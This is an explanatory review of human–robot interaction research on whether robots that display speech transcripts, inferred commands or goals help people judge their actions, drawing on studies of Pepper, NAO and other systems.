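# Social robots that show which instructions they recognise: effects on human judgement

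## What can a robot show about the instructions it recognises?

A social robot is a physical machine built to interact with people through speech, gesture or other social behaviour. Such robots greet visitors in museums and shops, keep people company in care homes, and fetch and carry things in research laboratories. People mostly instruct them by talking, then see the robot act. It may answer, turn its head, drive off or come back with something. People do not see the words the speech recogniser produced or the task the software derived from them, so when the action is odd they have to guess why.

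Designers can reveal some of this hidden processing. The humanoid robot Pepper, for instance, has a tablet on its chest that by default displays the words its software recognised. A transparency cue is anything a robot displays, says or does that reveals part of its internal processing, such as text, a spoken "I'm fetching the cup", a light, a glance or an image projected on the floor. Whether a cue helps depends a good deal on which part of the processing it reveals and on what people are trying to judge.

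### From sound to movement

Suppose someone in a shared kitchen says to a robot, "take the green cup to Anna", but the recogniser returns "take the clean cup to Anna". The counter has a used green cup and a clean white one on it, so the robot brings Anna the white one. *SIFToM* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design of a speech-driven robot, in which one module turns speech into text and another then parses the text into a symbolic command for the robot to execute. This process can be divided more finely into seven stages.

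| Stage | In the kitchen | What a cue could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Six words over a running tap | A light showing that the microphone picked up speech |
| Speech transcript | "take the clean cup to Anna" | The words, on a screen |
| Extracted command | Action: bring. Object: clean cup. Recipient: Anna | The command, on a screen or read back aloud |
| Inferred goal | Anna should have a clean cup | The goal, perhaps with a degree of confidence |
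| Reasoning | The white cup came out of the dishwasher, so it is the clean one | A sentence giving the reason |
| Execution state | Searching, grasping, carrying | "Looking for the clean cup" |
| Movement | The arm reaches for the white cup | Gaze and an arm path that single out one cup early |

Noise, an unfamiliar accent, a mispronounced word or timing can make speech hard to recognise. *Should robots display what they hear?* (Rudaz and Licoppe, 2025) describes a Pepper robot in a Paris science museum. The robot treated 200 milliseconds of silence as the end of a turn, so it could miss the rest of a sentence if the speaker hesitated after "take the". When its speech recogniser returned nothing, it showed a question mark and said something like "Huh?".

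A wrong transcript can be hard to notice because it often reads well. Engineers usually score transcripts by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In a six-word instruction, transcribing "green" as "clean" gives an error rate of 17%. Dropping "the" gives the same rate but does no harm. Ying and colleagues found no reliable correlation between word error rate and how often a system inferred the right task (r = −0.12, p = 0.79), though they compared only a few systems. A high recognition score can also obscure which kinds of instruction are misrecognised. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) reports 98% accuracy for a voice-controlled robot arm, based on three people speaking 30 commands each, but all the misrecognitions occurred in the longer, multi-step instructions.

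A robot can recognise every word of an instruction and still extract the wrong command. Huo, Gnanasambandam and Zhang (2026), in *Precise Robot Command Understanding Using Grammar-Constrained Large Language Models*, use a common format in which a frame names the action and labelled elements fill in the details. A request to bring Anna a clean cup becomes a frame called Bringing, with the clean cup as its Theme and Anna as its Beneficiary. For their example "take the laptop and the book on the table on the couch", one sample output has the robot grasp the laptop and bring the book to the couch, but the training data give a single action, bringing the laptop to the couch.

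Some systems go beyond the command and estimate what the person is trying to achieve. The SIFToM model of Ying and colleagues first converts the transcript into a task for the robot. If that task is valid and the language model gives it a high enough probability, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the model looks at what the person has been doing and weighs both kinds of evidence:

P(robot's task | person's actions, transcript) ∝ P(robot's task | transcript) × Σ P(person's actions | person's own task) × P(joint goal)

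The sum runs over the joint goals that would give the robot this task. Suppose, for illustration, that the transcript supports the clean cup over the green one by 0.7 to 0.3, and that both joint goals are equally likely beforehand. If the speaker has been laying a table all in green, and that behaviour is five times as likely when the green cup is wanted, the products are 0.7 for the clean cup and 1.5 for the green one, which gives the green cup a probability of 68%. In 36 videos of a person making breakfast amid household noise, SIFToM picked the right task 83% of the time, against 50% for a speech recogniser and language model without the visual context. Human viewers got all of them right.

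In one demonstration the recogniser returned "Can you pass the CD box?", but the robot had observed a bowl and milk on the table and correctly fetched the cereal. A screen showing the transcript would have led people to expect a mistake. In the kitchen case, by contrast, the recognition error may go uncorrected. A clean cup is a sensible thing to ask for and there is one on the counter, so the request may well pass the plausibility check, in which case the model does not use the context that would have corrected it.

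Errors can also occur after the robot has chosen a goal. The vision system may mistake a turquoise mug for the green cup, or the robot may find the wrong Anna. A robot that stands still may be searching, waiting for someone to move or recovering from a failed grasp, and onlookers need a cue about its execution state to tell which. Its arm may also start along a path that would suit either cup, so onlookers can't tell which one it is reaching for until the gripper closes.

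### What a language model changes

The transcript of a user's words shows nearly everything a rule-based chatbot uses to choose its reply. The Pepper robot in the museum matched recognised words against stored responses on about 70 topics, and Rudaz and Licoppe note that it based each reply only on the words shown on its tablet. It did not use tone, gesture or the speaker's appearance. If the words matched nothing, the robot displayed them and said that it did not know how to respond.

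A fixed grammar also works from the transcript, but it accepts only the sentence patterns that its developers wrote down. A language model can handle looser phrasing and fill in what the speaker left out, but its output is less predictable. Huo and colleagues compared a grammar, a fine-tuned language model and a hybrid in which a grammar checks the model's output and prompts the model again if the form is invalid. Their results on 66 test commands, converted from percentages to counts, are as follows.

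| System | Exactly right | Well-formed but different from the reference | No usable command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 14 | 33 | 19 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 24 | 25 | 17 |
| Hybrid | 32 | 18 | 16 |

The grammar failed outright when it met an unexpected word, and the language model did so when it chatted back instead of issuing a command. These failures are easy to notice. A display could help with the cases in the middle column, where the robot has a valid command and may not look hesitant. Exact matching is a strict test, and 11 of the hybrid's 18 deviations shared at least three quarters of their content with the reference. Still, a grammar checks only form, so it would accept "Bring the clean cup to Anna" whether or not that was the instruction.

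Newer systems skip the transcript. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compares the two-step arrangement with models that derive a command directly from sound. When "Heat down" was spoken over background chatter, the recogniser wrote "Feet down", and the language model then produced a command to deactivate the feet. The direct model correctly turned down the heat. On a set of smart-home commands, the larger direct model got 55% right when the chatter was as loud as the speaker, against 45% for the two-step system. In quiet conditions the two were nearly level. The direct models had less of an advantage on details, which would include the colour of a cup. One chose rock when asked for rap music, although the two-step system had transcribed the request correctly.

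Similar designs now exist for robots that run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a language instruction into movement. The model in *VLAS* (2025) takes raw speech and can also use the speaker's voiceprint, which a transcript does not include. Nan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Late Breaking Results*, compressed 1,500 frames of speech into 32 numerical tokens and passed them directly to the network that controls the arm. The robot started to move after 109 milliseconds instead of 324, but it completed 86 to 89% of tasks on two benchmark sets, compared with about 95% for the version that works from text.

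Such a robot has no transcript to show. Its makers could add a separate speech recogniser and display its output, but that output would play no part in producing the action, and the "Feet down" case shows how far displayed words and actions can diverge. If a single network turns sound into movement, there may be no extracted command to show either. The robot can still give cues about its execution state and movement. It can also explain its actions in words, but these explanations may not reflect what produced them.

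Robots often act on a command without showing it, even when it exists in readable form. In *ImageInThat*, Mahadevan, Mutlu and colleagues (2025) divide instructing a robot into capturing what the user intends, translating it into a command or program, presenting that for confirmation, and executing it. They observe that systems driven by natural language often skip the confirmation. Without it, the speaker in the kitchen would find out about the clean cup from Anna.

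### Transparency, explainability and legibility

Researchers define "transparency" in several ways. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024) collects definitions that equate it with predictability, with users' understanding of a robot's abilities and intent, and with the robot offering explanations. Rudaz and Licoppe adopt a distinction from earlier work that is more useful for sorting displays. Transparency concerns what the robot is doing and which parts of its processing people can see, while explainability concerns why it is doing it. "Bringing the clean cup to Anna" is a transparent display in this sense, and "I chose the white cup because it came out of the dishwasher" is an explanation.

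Legibility is how quickly and correctly an observer can infer a robot's goal from its behaviour. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with predictability, which is how well a movement matches the expectations of someone who already knows the goal. If the goal is a white cup, a straight reach for it is predictable to a person who knows that. If a green cup stands right beside it, a reach that swings out early to the white cup's side is more legible to people who don't know the goal. Roboticists have a formula for scoring such paths.

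A widely used scheme for deciding what to display comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, start from the psychologist Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, a person's working knowledge of a changing environment. Endsley distinguished perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. The model sorts the information that a machine can offer in the same way:

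- Level 1, for perception: its current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. The robot is bringing the clean cup to Anna.
- Level 2, for comprehension: its reasoning and the constraints it has taken into account. Only the white cup came from the dishwasher.
- Level 3, for projection: predicted outcomes, the chance of success and the uncertainty about both. It will reach Anna in half a minute and will probably not spill anything.

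In Endsley's account, each level builds on the one below. Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separate kinds of information, so an operator short of time might need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. Their scheme has no obvious place for a transcript, which is evidence about the robot's input rather than its plans. All three displays in the kitchen could be accurate and consistent with one another even if the robot had misheard a word. The speaker would catch the mistake only by noticing "clean" in the goal. A later review, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), comes closer to addressing this problem. It describes a simulated robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers and whose display includes its interpretation of what its human teammates are doing. The soldiers can compare that interpretation with what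 they are actually doing.

### What a display lets people do

A person who reads "clean cup" on a robot's chest still needs some way to act on it. The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the word "affordance" for the actions an environment makes possible for a particular person or animal. These affordances are relationships that exist whether or not anyone notices them. Don Norman, who brought the term into design, argues in *Affordances and Design* that designers care more about perceived affordances, the actions a user believes are possible. He points out that every screen affords touching, but only some respond to it. A cursor that appears under the finger is feedback rather than an affordance.

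By that standard, the words on the tablet are feedback. Anyone who can read them from where they are standing can check which instruction the robot recognised. Correction also requires the robot to accept an interruption before it reaches Anna, and the speaker to realise that it will. A line of text that looks like a button but does not respond to touch misleads people about what they can do. If the robot would obey "no, the green one" but gives no hint of this, people may never discover that affordance.

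In *Signifiers, not affordances*, Norman (2008) defines a "signifier" as any perceivable cue that people can interpret, whether or not it is deliberate. He gives the example of a station platform, where waiting people suggest that the train has not come yet and an empty platform suggests that it has left. Such inferences are useful but sometimes wrong. Robots constantly produce accidental signifiers. A pause while a server responds can look like doubt, and a head turning towards a noise can look like interest in a cup that happens to be in the same direction. People will interpret these cues along with whatever the designer chose to display.

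### Accurate judgements and favourable ones

When the robot brings the white cup instead of the green one, the people in the kitchen may want to know different things. They may wonder whether it will go back for the green cup, whether it understood the request, or whether the fault was in the hearing, the parsing or the camera. They may also wonder whether to let it carry the soup, and whether to blame the speaker for mumbling or the manufacturer for the microphone.

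A transcript mainly helps people work out where an error arose, while an execution display mainly helps them predict what the robot will do next. Researchers can score most of these judgements. They can check predictions against the robot's next move, judgements of its understanding against what the speaker meant, diagnoses against the software's log, and decisions to rely on the robot against whether it was right. They can't score blame this way, but it usually rests on a belief about the cause, which they can check against the log.

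Many experiments measure how much people say they trust or like the robot, which is different from how well they judge when to rely on it. Chen and colleagues use signal detection theory to classify an operator's decisions. Accepting a correct action is a hit and overriding it is a miss; accepting a wrong action is a false alarm and overriding it is a correct rejection. If a robot gets 80 of 100 requests right, a user who never intervenes makes 80 good decisions. A user who reads the display, stops 15 of the 20 wrong actions and needlessly stops 5 of the right ones makes 90, but may well report less trust after seeing so many errors. Chen and colleagues do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because a display that reveals that a system is unreliable should lower it. Mazzola and colleagues use the term "justified trust" for confidence that matches what a robot can do and rests on enough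 information to understand its behaviour.

Good experiments therefore measure both understanding and trust. In a study of the supply-carrying robot that the 2018 review summarises, each participant worked with four versions of its display. When the display showed the robot's predictions as well as its state and reasoning, participants gave better answers to factual questions about why it acted and what it would do next, and they reported more trust. Adding information about uncertainty improved neither result further. The factual questions were needed to show that understanding had risen along with trust. They need care, however, because a display that states the robot's predictions partly gives participants the answers to questions about what it will do next.

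The most thorough questionnaire on the subject, the Transparency Of RObots Scale (TOROS), measures perceptions. Angelopoulos and colleagues developed it in English, German and Italian. They began with 64 statements, divided evenly among explainability, legibility, predictability and "meta-understanding", their term for a person's overall picture of how the robot works. In the first experiment, 322 people looked at pictures of a robot heading for its charging station and rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. The scene had eight versions, in which the robot's behaviour was high or low in explainability, legibility and predictability.

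The team then used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer alike, and dropped statements that fitted poorly or duplicated others. The remaining 26 statements formed three groups, and meta-understanding was no longer a group of its own. Illegibility has ten statements, such as "The robot's overall functioning is a mystery to me". Explainability has seven, about whether the robot's explanations are clear and useful. Predictability has nine, about whether the robot's next actions are easy to foresee.

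In a second experiment, 901 people watched a video of Pepper behaving either transparently or opaquely. The three-group structure fitted the English and Italian answers well and the German ones less well. The pattern of answers was similar enough across the languages to suggest a common structure, but speakers of different languages seem to use some items differently, so average scores from different countries are not strictly comparable. The scale was internally consistent within each language, and scores for the two videos differed by about two standard deviations, compared with 0.7 standard deviations for trust in the robot's performance.

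In the first experiment, giving the robot better explanations raised its Predictability score more than making its behaviour more predictable did. Explanations accounted for 12% of the variance left after other factors, and the predictability manipulation for 7%. People who are given a reason apparently come to feel that they could have predicted the action. TOROS has no items with right answers, so it doesn't test whether they could have. Someone who expects the robot to bring the green cup can agree strongly that "It is clear to me what the robot does" while it is bringing the white one. No participant in either experiment spoke to a robot or was misheard by one, and the team names live interaction as the next step in validating the scale.

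## Does a transcript of what the robot heard help people judge its replies?

Pepper is one of the few social robots that show a speech transcript as standard. The words appear in a strip called the speechbar, along the top of the robot's chest tablet. *Managing Conversation Feedbacks*, a guide for developers from Pepper's maker, Aldebaran, describes the speechbar as a way for people to tell whether the robot is listening, whether it is picking up a voice and what it has understood. When Rudaz and Licoppe began studying how such transcripts affect people, they found no earlier research on this for robots, phones or voice assistants.

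### How the speechbar works

Pepper's shoulders glow blue while it is listening, and the strip shows an animation when the microphones pick up a voice. Once the person has been silent for 200 milliseconds, the recognised words appear and stay for three seconds. The strip is always visible by default, but developers can choose versions that disappear when the robot stops listening.

In the museum where Rudaz and Licoppe studied Pepper, if the chatbot had an answer to the words the robot had recognised, Pepper began to speak and gesture at the same moment as it displayed them. Otherwise people got a warning, either a question mark if the speech recogniser had returned nothing or a statement from Pepper that it did not know how to respond.

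The tablet showed misheard sentences in the same way as correct ones, so people got no warning when the recogniser returned the wrong words and the chatbot had an answer to them. The remote recogniser returned confidence scores with its guesses, but the tablet did not show them.

Aldebaran's guide calls the words in the strip the "understood" text, which overstates what the strip shows. Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025), in *Everything Counts*, analyse a recording from the same museum. A visitor they call Tom says goodbye to Pepper with "salut", which can mean hello or goodbye in French. The tablet correctly shows "salut", but Pepper replies "bonjour", as if Tom had just arrived. Anyone who reads the tablet can rule out a hearing error but still has to guess what went wrong after that.

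*Setting Up Pepper For Autonomous Navigation And Personalized Interaction With Users* (2017) describes an earlier use of the same tablet. It captioned the robot's own speech, showed "Processing Audio Input" while the recogniser was working, and had a text field where people could type words outside the recogniser's vocabulary, such as foreign names. In the museum the tablet showed only transcripts, so visitors who spotted an error could only repeat the sentence.

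### Where people look

Rudaz and Licoppe made their recordings in July 2022 at the Cité des Sciences et de l'Industrie. In the museum's hall they filmed 100 encounters with passing visitors, who received no explanation of the robot or of the words on its tablet. They recorded another 108 in a laboratory open to the public, where one person in each encounter wore eye-tracking glasses. The researchers asked these participants only to talk to Pepper for between two and five minutes, and randomly assigned them to a robot that displayed transcripts or to one whose tablet stayed blank. The robot otherwise behaved the same.

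The gaze analysis covered 22 randomly chosen people from each group. It used the three seconds after each of their first 20 turns, when the transcript was on the tablet or would have been. Each person's gaze over these 60 seconds was divided as follows.

| Group | Looking at the transcript area | Looking at the body and head |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript shown | 27 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Tablet blank | 6 seconds | 38 seconds |

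Both groups spent about three quarters of the minute looking at the robot. The transcript changed which part of the robot people looked at, cutting the time they spent on its body and head by more than half. The paper reports 10 degrees of freedom for a test on the transcript group, but a group of 22 people should give 21. This is probably a misprint, because the p-value fits 21, and the difference between the groups' means is large in any case.

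Attention to the transcript also grew slightly over the 20 turns. The fitted increase was about 3 milliseconds in every 50, and the passage of time explained 1.5% of the variation. The researchers averaged across people before fitting the line, so it doesn't show how many individuals changed their habits. People seem to read much less while they are still composing a sentence. *Desirable Unfamiliarity* (2025) tracked the eyes of 20 people dictating text and found that they spent 7 to 11% of that time actively reading. Pepper's visitors, by contrast, had just finished speaking and were waiting for an answer.

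Pepper starts its reply as the transcript appears, so someone who is reading can still hear the answer but may miss the gesture that goes with it. This is a real drawback if the gesture carries information.

In 23 of the 54 encounters with a transcript, someone visibly or audibly referred to it, often several times. In nine of those 23, someone used it to reinterpret something the robot had already done. The gaze figures don't show how people used the transcript.

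### How a fitting reply becomes a mistake

Rudaz and Licoppe study two of these encounters in detail using conversation analysis, a method from sociology. They go through each recording moment by moment and examine how each participant treats what the others have just said or done. On this approach, a robot's action becomes a mistake when the people present treat it as one.

In one encounter, a woman asks Pepper to look up. The recogniser returns the French verb "laver" (to clean) instead of "lever" (to raise), and Pepper replies that it does not have this feature. That would be a sensible answer to her request, and she doesn't question it. She turns to a man who is watching and complains that the robot scares her. He has been reading the tablet and tells her that Pepper took "look up" as "clean up" because she isn't speaking loudly enough. The words have already disappeared from the tablet,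 but she points at it and asks, "it wrote clean up?" She then repeats her request to Pepper, stressing the misrecognised word.

After the man spoke, Pepper's reply still counted as a refusal, but not of her request. At first she had reason to think that Pepper could not look up. Once she knew about the transcript, she had no evidence either way, so it made sense to ask again. The man's explanation was less certain, because the tablet showed which word the recogniser had got wrong but not why. "Laver" and "lever" differ by one vowel, so a louder voice may not have helped.

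In the other encounter, a woman asks "can I shake your hand?", and the tablet shows "can you close your hand". Pepper raises its left arm, which she takes as the start of a handshake. It then lowers that arm and raises the right one, so she frees her right hand from the object she is holding and reaches out, but the robot's hand is closed. A man who has been checking the tablet throughout the visit stays silent until the awkward sequence is over, then says "no but" and explains that the robot understood "close the hand".

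Until he spoke, the woman had been treating Pepper's movements as its half of a clumsy handshake. His "no" implies that there had been no handshake. Rudaz and Licoppe leave open whether she was only playing along, so we can't be sure she ever believed there was one. Still, the two people had treated the same movements as different actions, and the words on the tablet showed which of them was right.

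Both reinterpretations were accurate, because the chatbot used only the transcribed words and each man had read them. In the group with the blank tablet, the researchers found no such corrections, and no point at which people had to settle what Pepper had heard before they could go on. The recogniser was the same and presumably made as many errors, but those visitors could not see them.

Sometimes people react to the transcript and ignore the reply. In an earlier paper on the same recordings, *Public speech recognition transcripts as a configuring parameter in human-agents interactions*, Rudaz and Licoppe (2025) describe a man who asks Pepper "what is your job?". The tablet shows "what is your mel", and he throws his head back and walks away when Pepper has only said "I heard". A woman then repeats the question with longer pauses between the words. She too starts reacting before the answer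 has any content, then points at the tablet, laughs and talks to the man while Pepper is still speaking.

These two visitors judged how well the robot had heard and assumed that its reply would be worthless. That assumption was reasonable with this chatbot, but it would be less reasonable with a system such as SIFToM, which fetched the cereal even though its recogniser had returned "CD box".

At other times people let an error pass. When Tom tells Pepper "je dois y aller" ("I have to go"), the tablet shows "je peux y aller" ("I can go"). Pepper says "alright", Tom says goodbye, and neither he nor his companion mentions the wrong verb. Earlier in the encounter, the tablet had helped Tom with timing. A question mark appeared while he was still asking a question, probably because Pepper was reacting to something he had muttered earlier, and he hurried to finish. His words then appeared on the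 tablet as Pepper answered.

The two main fragments show that a transcript can make people see a reply they had accepted as a mistake. Rudaz and Licoppe picked them because they show this unusually clearly, so they are little evidence of how often it happens. The count of nine encounters in 54 is more informative, but it leaves out mishearings that people overlooked and replies that happened to suit what people had said. In both fragments, a bystander read the transcript while someone else dealt with the robot. Bystanders began at least one of the exchanges about the transcript in eight of the 23 encounters, so speakers often noticed the words themselves. Still, a person alone with a robot has to follow its movements and also catch a line of text that lasts three seconds.

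### Matching words or coordinated action

Rudaz and Licoppe interpret these episodes using two views of what it means to understand someone. The view they call cognitivist is that two parties understand each other when they have similar representations of the world. The woman said "shake", so the robot must have registered "shake". The interactionist view is that they understand each other when their actions fit together well enough for both to carry on.

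People in conversation have to rely on how well each action fits the one before, because they can't see which words another person heard. Rudaz and Licoppe imagine a listener in a noisy place who hears nothing but laughs after a joke, so nothing seems to need repair. Kenneth Liberman called one version of this "gratuitous concurrence", which means claiming to understand something when you don't, for instance by saying "oh" or "yes" to keep the talk going. Pepper can't do this in the same way, because its tablet shows what it is agreeing with.

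The transcript also limits what people can take the robot's actions to mean. Many robot movements can pass as a suitable response to several different things, a property that Rudaz and Licoppe call "sequential plasticity". For example, people can take a raised arm for the start of a handshake until they read in the transcript that the robot heard "can you close your hand".

A transcript doesn't completely remove people's freedom to interpret what the robot does. During one of Tom's attempts to say goodbye, Pepper puts its hands on its hips and then stretches its left fist into the air. Tom watches, then raises his own fist and says "salut" with a small thrust towards the robot, turning the two movements into a farewell. The tablet had just displayed his previous sentence correctly. Tom was still free to treat the odd gesture as part of a goodbye, which might have been harder if the transcript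 had been wrong.

Rudaz and Licoppe conclude that designers should not show transcripts systematically without considering the setting. They argue that in a leisurely conversation, a transcript can draw attention to small mismatches that people would normally let pass, and so remove a vagueness that conversation needs. Their conclusion criticises Pepper's default setting, and Rudaz knew the company well, having done his doctoral research at Aldebaran (Mauriac, 2024, *Human-machine interaction in the ChatGPT era*). They are more tentative about their philosophical reading, acknowledging that the recordings can't show whether visitors cared about the robot's inner state or only about the words in front of them.

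### When a lucky reply does harm

The difference between "have to go" and "can go" had no practical effect. But suppose Anna is allergic to nuts and someone in the shared kitchen says "don't give Anna the walnut cake". The recogniser drops the "don't", and the robot says "all right". That reply fits both versions of the sentence, so by the interactionist standard the conversation goes well until Anna is given the cake.

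With a transcript, the speaker can notice the missing word in time to stop the robot. A defender of that standard could reply that the misunderstanding comes to light anyway, because handing over the cake is also part of the interaction, but that is the action the speaker was trying to prevent.

Whether a transcript is worth the interruptions it causes depends on the setting. Suppose a robot mishears 10 utterances in 100 but still gives a fitting reply to six of those 10. A transcript could reveal six errors that people might not notice from the replies alone. In small talk, this might interrupt the conversation six times for little benefit. If people are sending the robot on errands, they get six chances to prevent a wrong delivery, and preventing one serious mistake could justify all the interruptions. These numbers are invented, because the museum study didn't measure how often Pepper's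 replies fitted by luck.

Small talk carries some risk too. Several replies in a row that fit only by chance can lead people to overestimate how well a robot hears, and they may rely on that impression when they later ask for something important.

The disagreement with Rudaz and Licoppe is narrower than it first appears. They limit their design advice to leisurely conversation, as opposed to heavily task-oriented settings. They also suggest that transcripts may be a "lesser evil" that causes more repairs but prevents deeper misunderstandings. In their earlier paper, they acknowledge that Pepper's transcript made misunderstandings easier to identify and repair, though it made the conversation somewhat less smooth. They leave open the ethical question of whether a robot should be able to hide what it heard, as people can.

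Newer robots may more often give lucky replies, which seem to fit even though the robot misheard. Pepper's chatbot chose from stored answers, so when it misheard a word, it often gave an answer that was plainly off the subject or said it had none. A language model can produce a fluent response to almost anything. Rudaz and colleagues also recorded people using ChatGPT's voice mode in 2025. In one recording, the voice agent tells a man learning a card game that players generally start with ten cards each. When he says his friend would rather play with three, it says three cards is perfect to start with, and another player smiles at the contradiction.

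The voice agent had heard the man correctly. But a system this accommodating would probably have replied just as smoothly if it had misheard the number, so a smooth reply is poor evidence that the system heard correctly. This makes a transcript more useful, as long as the language model bases its reply on that transcript.

### What revealing recognition does to trust and privacy concerns

A display that helps people find errors may still make them trust the robot less or worry more about its microphones and cameras. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *What did you hear and what did you see?*, studied these attitudes with NAO, a small humanoid robot. They had usable data from 92 people at a large American university, with an average age of just under 21. Participants chose six commands from a long list and spoke them to the robot. NAO failed to respond at least once to each participant, and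 on average it ignored the first attempt at 2.3 of the six commands.

After each failure the experimenter paused the session. What participants saw next depended on which of four groups they were in:

- **Speech display.** A desktop monitor showed how confident the robot was in recognising their words. The experimenter explained that the confidence had been too low to trigger a response. NAO's default threshold is 50%.
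- **Face display.** The monitor showed the view from the robot's camera. The experimenter explained that NAO had not captured the participant's face.
- **Both displays.** Participants saw both panels and heard both explanations.
- **No display.** The experimenter only suggested changing their voice and waiting for the robot's eyes to turn blue.

Participants then tried the command again until it worked, and filled in a questionnaire at the end. The table gives the average scores with and without each display. "Acceptance" covers liking the robot and wanting to talk to it more or buy one like it, and "social presence" is the sense that an intelligent being is there with you.

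| Measure | With speech display | Without | With face display | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–7) | 5.48 | 5.51 | 5.58 | 5.41 |
| Privacy concerns (1–7) | 2.78 | 3.08 | 2.62 | 3.22 |
| Acceptance (1–7) | 5.09 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 5.02 |
| Social presence (1–10) | 6.36 | 6.54 | 6.71 | 6.17 |

The speech display had no reliable overall effect on privacy concerns, acceptance, social presence or trust. The face display reduced privacy concerns and increased acceptance. Its effect on social presence fell just short of statistical significance, and its effect on trust fell well short. The speech display lowered privacy concerns among people who did not see the face display, but raised them among people who did. Those who saw both displays were still less concerned than those who saw neither.

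The effects are modest, and the evidence for them is fairly weak, because all the significant p-values fall between 0.02 and 0.05 and the analysis tested three effects on each of four measures. Xu and colleagues suggest that trust may have been too high from the start to rise much further, and that unease at being tracked may have cancelled out any gain from understanding the robot.

The displays changed how worried people felt about privacy without changing what the robot collected, since NAO relied on its camera and microphone whether or not the monitor showed their output. Several participants said they were unconcerned because they had told the robot nothing personal, or because they were used to devices tracking them. Xu and colleagues find this lack of concern alarming, because faces and voices can identify people and link them to other records.

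The experiment can't show whether revealing a mishearing helps people judge a reply, because when NAO failed it stayed silent, and everyone already knew that something had gone wrong. The monitor could show why NAO had failed, but NAO never gave a plausible wrong reply that the monitor could expose. The questionnaire also didn't test whether participants could identify the cause of a failure.

The camera view was also more useful than the confidence figure, because it showed people whether their face was in the frame, so they could move until it was. People who saw the confidence figure could only try another tone of voice, which the experimenter also told the group with no display to do. This difference may be why only the camera view made people warm to the robot.

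### Showing a transcript only when it is needed

Rudaz and Licoppe suggest showing the transcript only when the recogniser's confidence is low, or showing the confidence alongside it. Either would help with mumbled or noisy speech but would do little about errors made with high confidence. Transcribing "green cup" as "clean cup" could easily be such an error.

They also suggest displaying a transcript only after the kinds of remark that people often repeat back to the speaker, such as a name, a date or a time. People repeat these because their next action may not show whether they registered them. If the rule also covered requests with serious consequences, the robot would display the instruction about the walnut cake, however confident the recogniser was, but not Tom's goodbyes. The robot would have to classify each remark from a transcript that might be wrong, though "give Anna the walnut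 cake" is recognisably a request even if the transcript omits the "don't".

A robot can also ask the speaker to clarify. The system in *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026) picks out the doubtful part of an utterance and asks only about that part. In one example it asked "What did you say before 'there anything'?" and recovered most of a sentence that the recogniser had missed. The method fails when the recogniser also gets the answer wrong. In another example, the system asked a speaker who was suggesting a whistle as a substitute for voice recognition to repeat the opening words. The recogniser transcribed the answer as "For hell yeah, the whistle", and the corrected text was no better than the original.

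A spoken question reaches people who aren't looking at the robot, but it takes up a turn in the conversation, and the robot asks it only when the system detects uncertainty. It also deals only with the words. Elahimanesh, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Say It or Grab It?*, built a mixed-reality system that lets people rearrange virtual panels by voice. The system responds with a summary of the change it inferred they wanted, and they can then refine or undo that change.

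## Does showing the command or goal a robot inferred help people catch misunderstandings?

A robot can transcribe speech correctly and still misinterpret it, as when Pepper took Tom's "salut" for a greeting. Displaying the extracted command or the inferred goal shows more of the robot's processing than a transcript does. In the kitchen, the display might read "Bring: clean cup. To: Anna", which the speaker can compare with what they meant.

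People can use a display of the inferred command or goal to work out why a robot failed, to correct it while it is moving, or to stop it before it starts. The evidence so far is strongest for correcting it while it is moving.

### Explaining a failure

In *Why robots should be technical*, Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues (2020) tested whether people explain a robot's failures better when they can see some of its processing. In their online survey, 122 people in the United States watched videos of someone teaching a robot called Johnny the name of a cup. In a successful lesson, the teacher says "Learn an object!", holds the cup up to the robot's camera and says "This is cup!" The robot replies that it will save the object as a cup.

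The lesson worked only if the teacher followed rules that most people wouldn't guess. The robot identified objects by a printed marker, much like a QR code. It accepted only exact phrases, and it expected each step in a fixed order. Participants watched three failed lessons, each of which broke one of these rules:

- The teacher held the cup with its marker turned away from the camera.
- The teacher said "It is a cup" instead of "This is a cup".
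- The teacher named the cup before showing it.

Each time the robot said "Sorry, but something went wrong!" and ended the lesson. Participants then had to explain why.

The researchers varied two kinds of help. Some participants first watched a video about the robot's hardware and software, which explained, for example, that it could recognise only the markers. Some saw a display during every lesson, with the robot's camera view, an icon for its current step and a chat window showing the speech it had recognised. The speech appeared in a green bubble if the robot could parse it as a command and in a red one if it could not. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups of unequal size.

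| | No display | Display |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction video | 24 people | 29 people |
| Instruction video | 38 people | 31 people |

Across the three failures, people who had both the instruction video and the display gave more correct explanations than any other group (p = 0.0002 against the group with neither). Neither the display alone (p = 0.75) nor the video alone (p = 0.22) made a reliable difference overall, although the video did help people explain the failure with the turned marker.

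Hindemith and colleagues say that the display alone worsened explanations of failures caused by the wrong phrase and the wrong order, perhaps because it overloaded people with information. But neither difference from the group with no help was statistically significant (p = 0.66 and p = 0.25). With fewer than 30 people in each group, the study could have missed some harm or benefit from the display.

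The display might need an introduction because its colours showed how the robot had classified each sentence, but people had to understand the robot's rules to work out what had gone wrong. A red bubble around "It is a cup" shows that the robot recognised the words correctly but could not use them. Someone who assumes that the robot understands ordinary English has no reason to suspect that the word "it" is the problem. When the teacher named the cup too early, the phrase itself was valid, so the bubble was presumably green. Viewers could explain that failure only if they knew that the robot expected to see the object first.

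Many participants got that knowledge from the successful lesson, which everyone watched first. They mostly identified the wrong phrase and the wrong order by comparing the failed lesson with the successful one. The turned marker was much easier to explain, and more than half said they had spotted it in the failed lesson itself.

People who explained all three failures rated the robot as less humanlike than people who explained none. They also rated its usability about 15 points higher on a 100-point scale, but they did not like it more or think it more intelligent. These are correlations, so they don't show that understanding the failures changed anyone's opinion.

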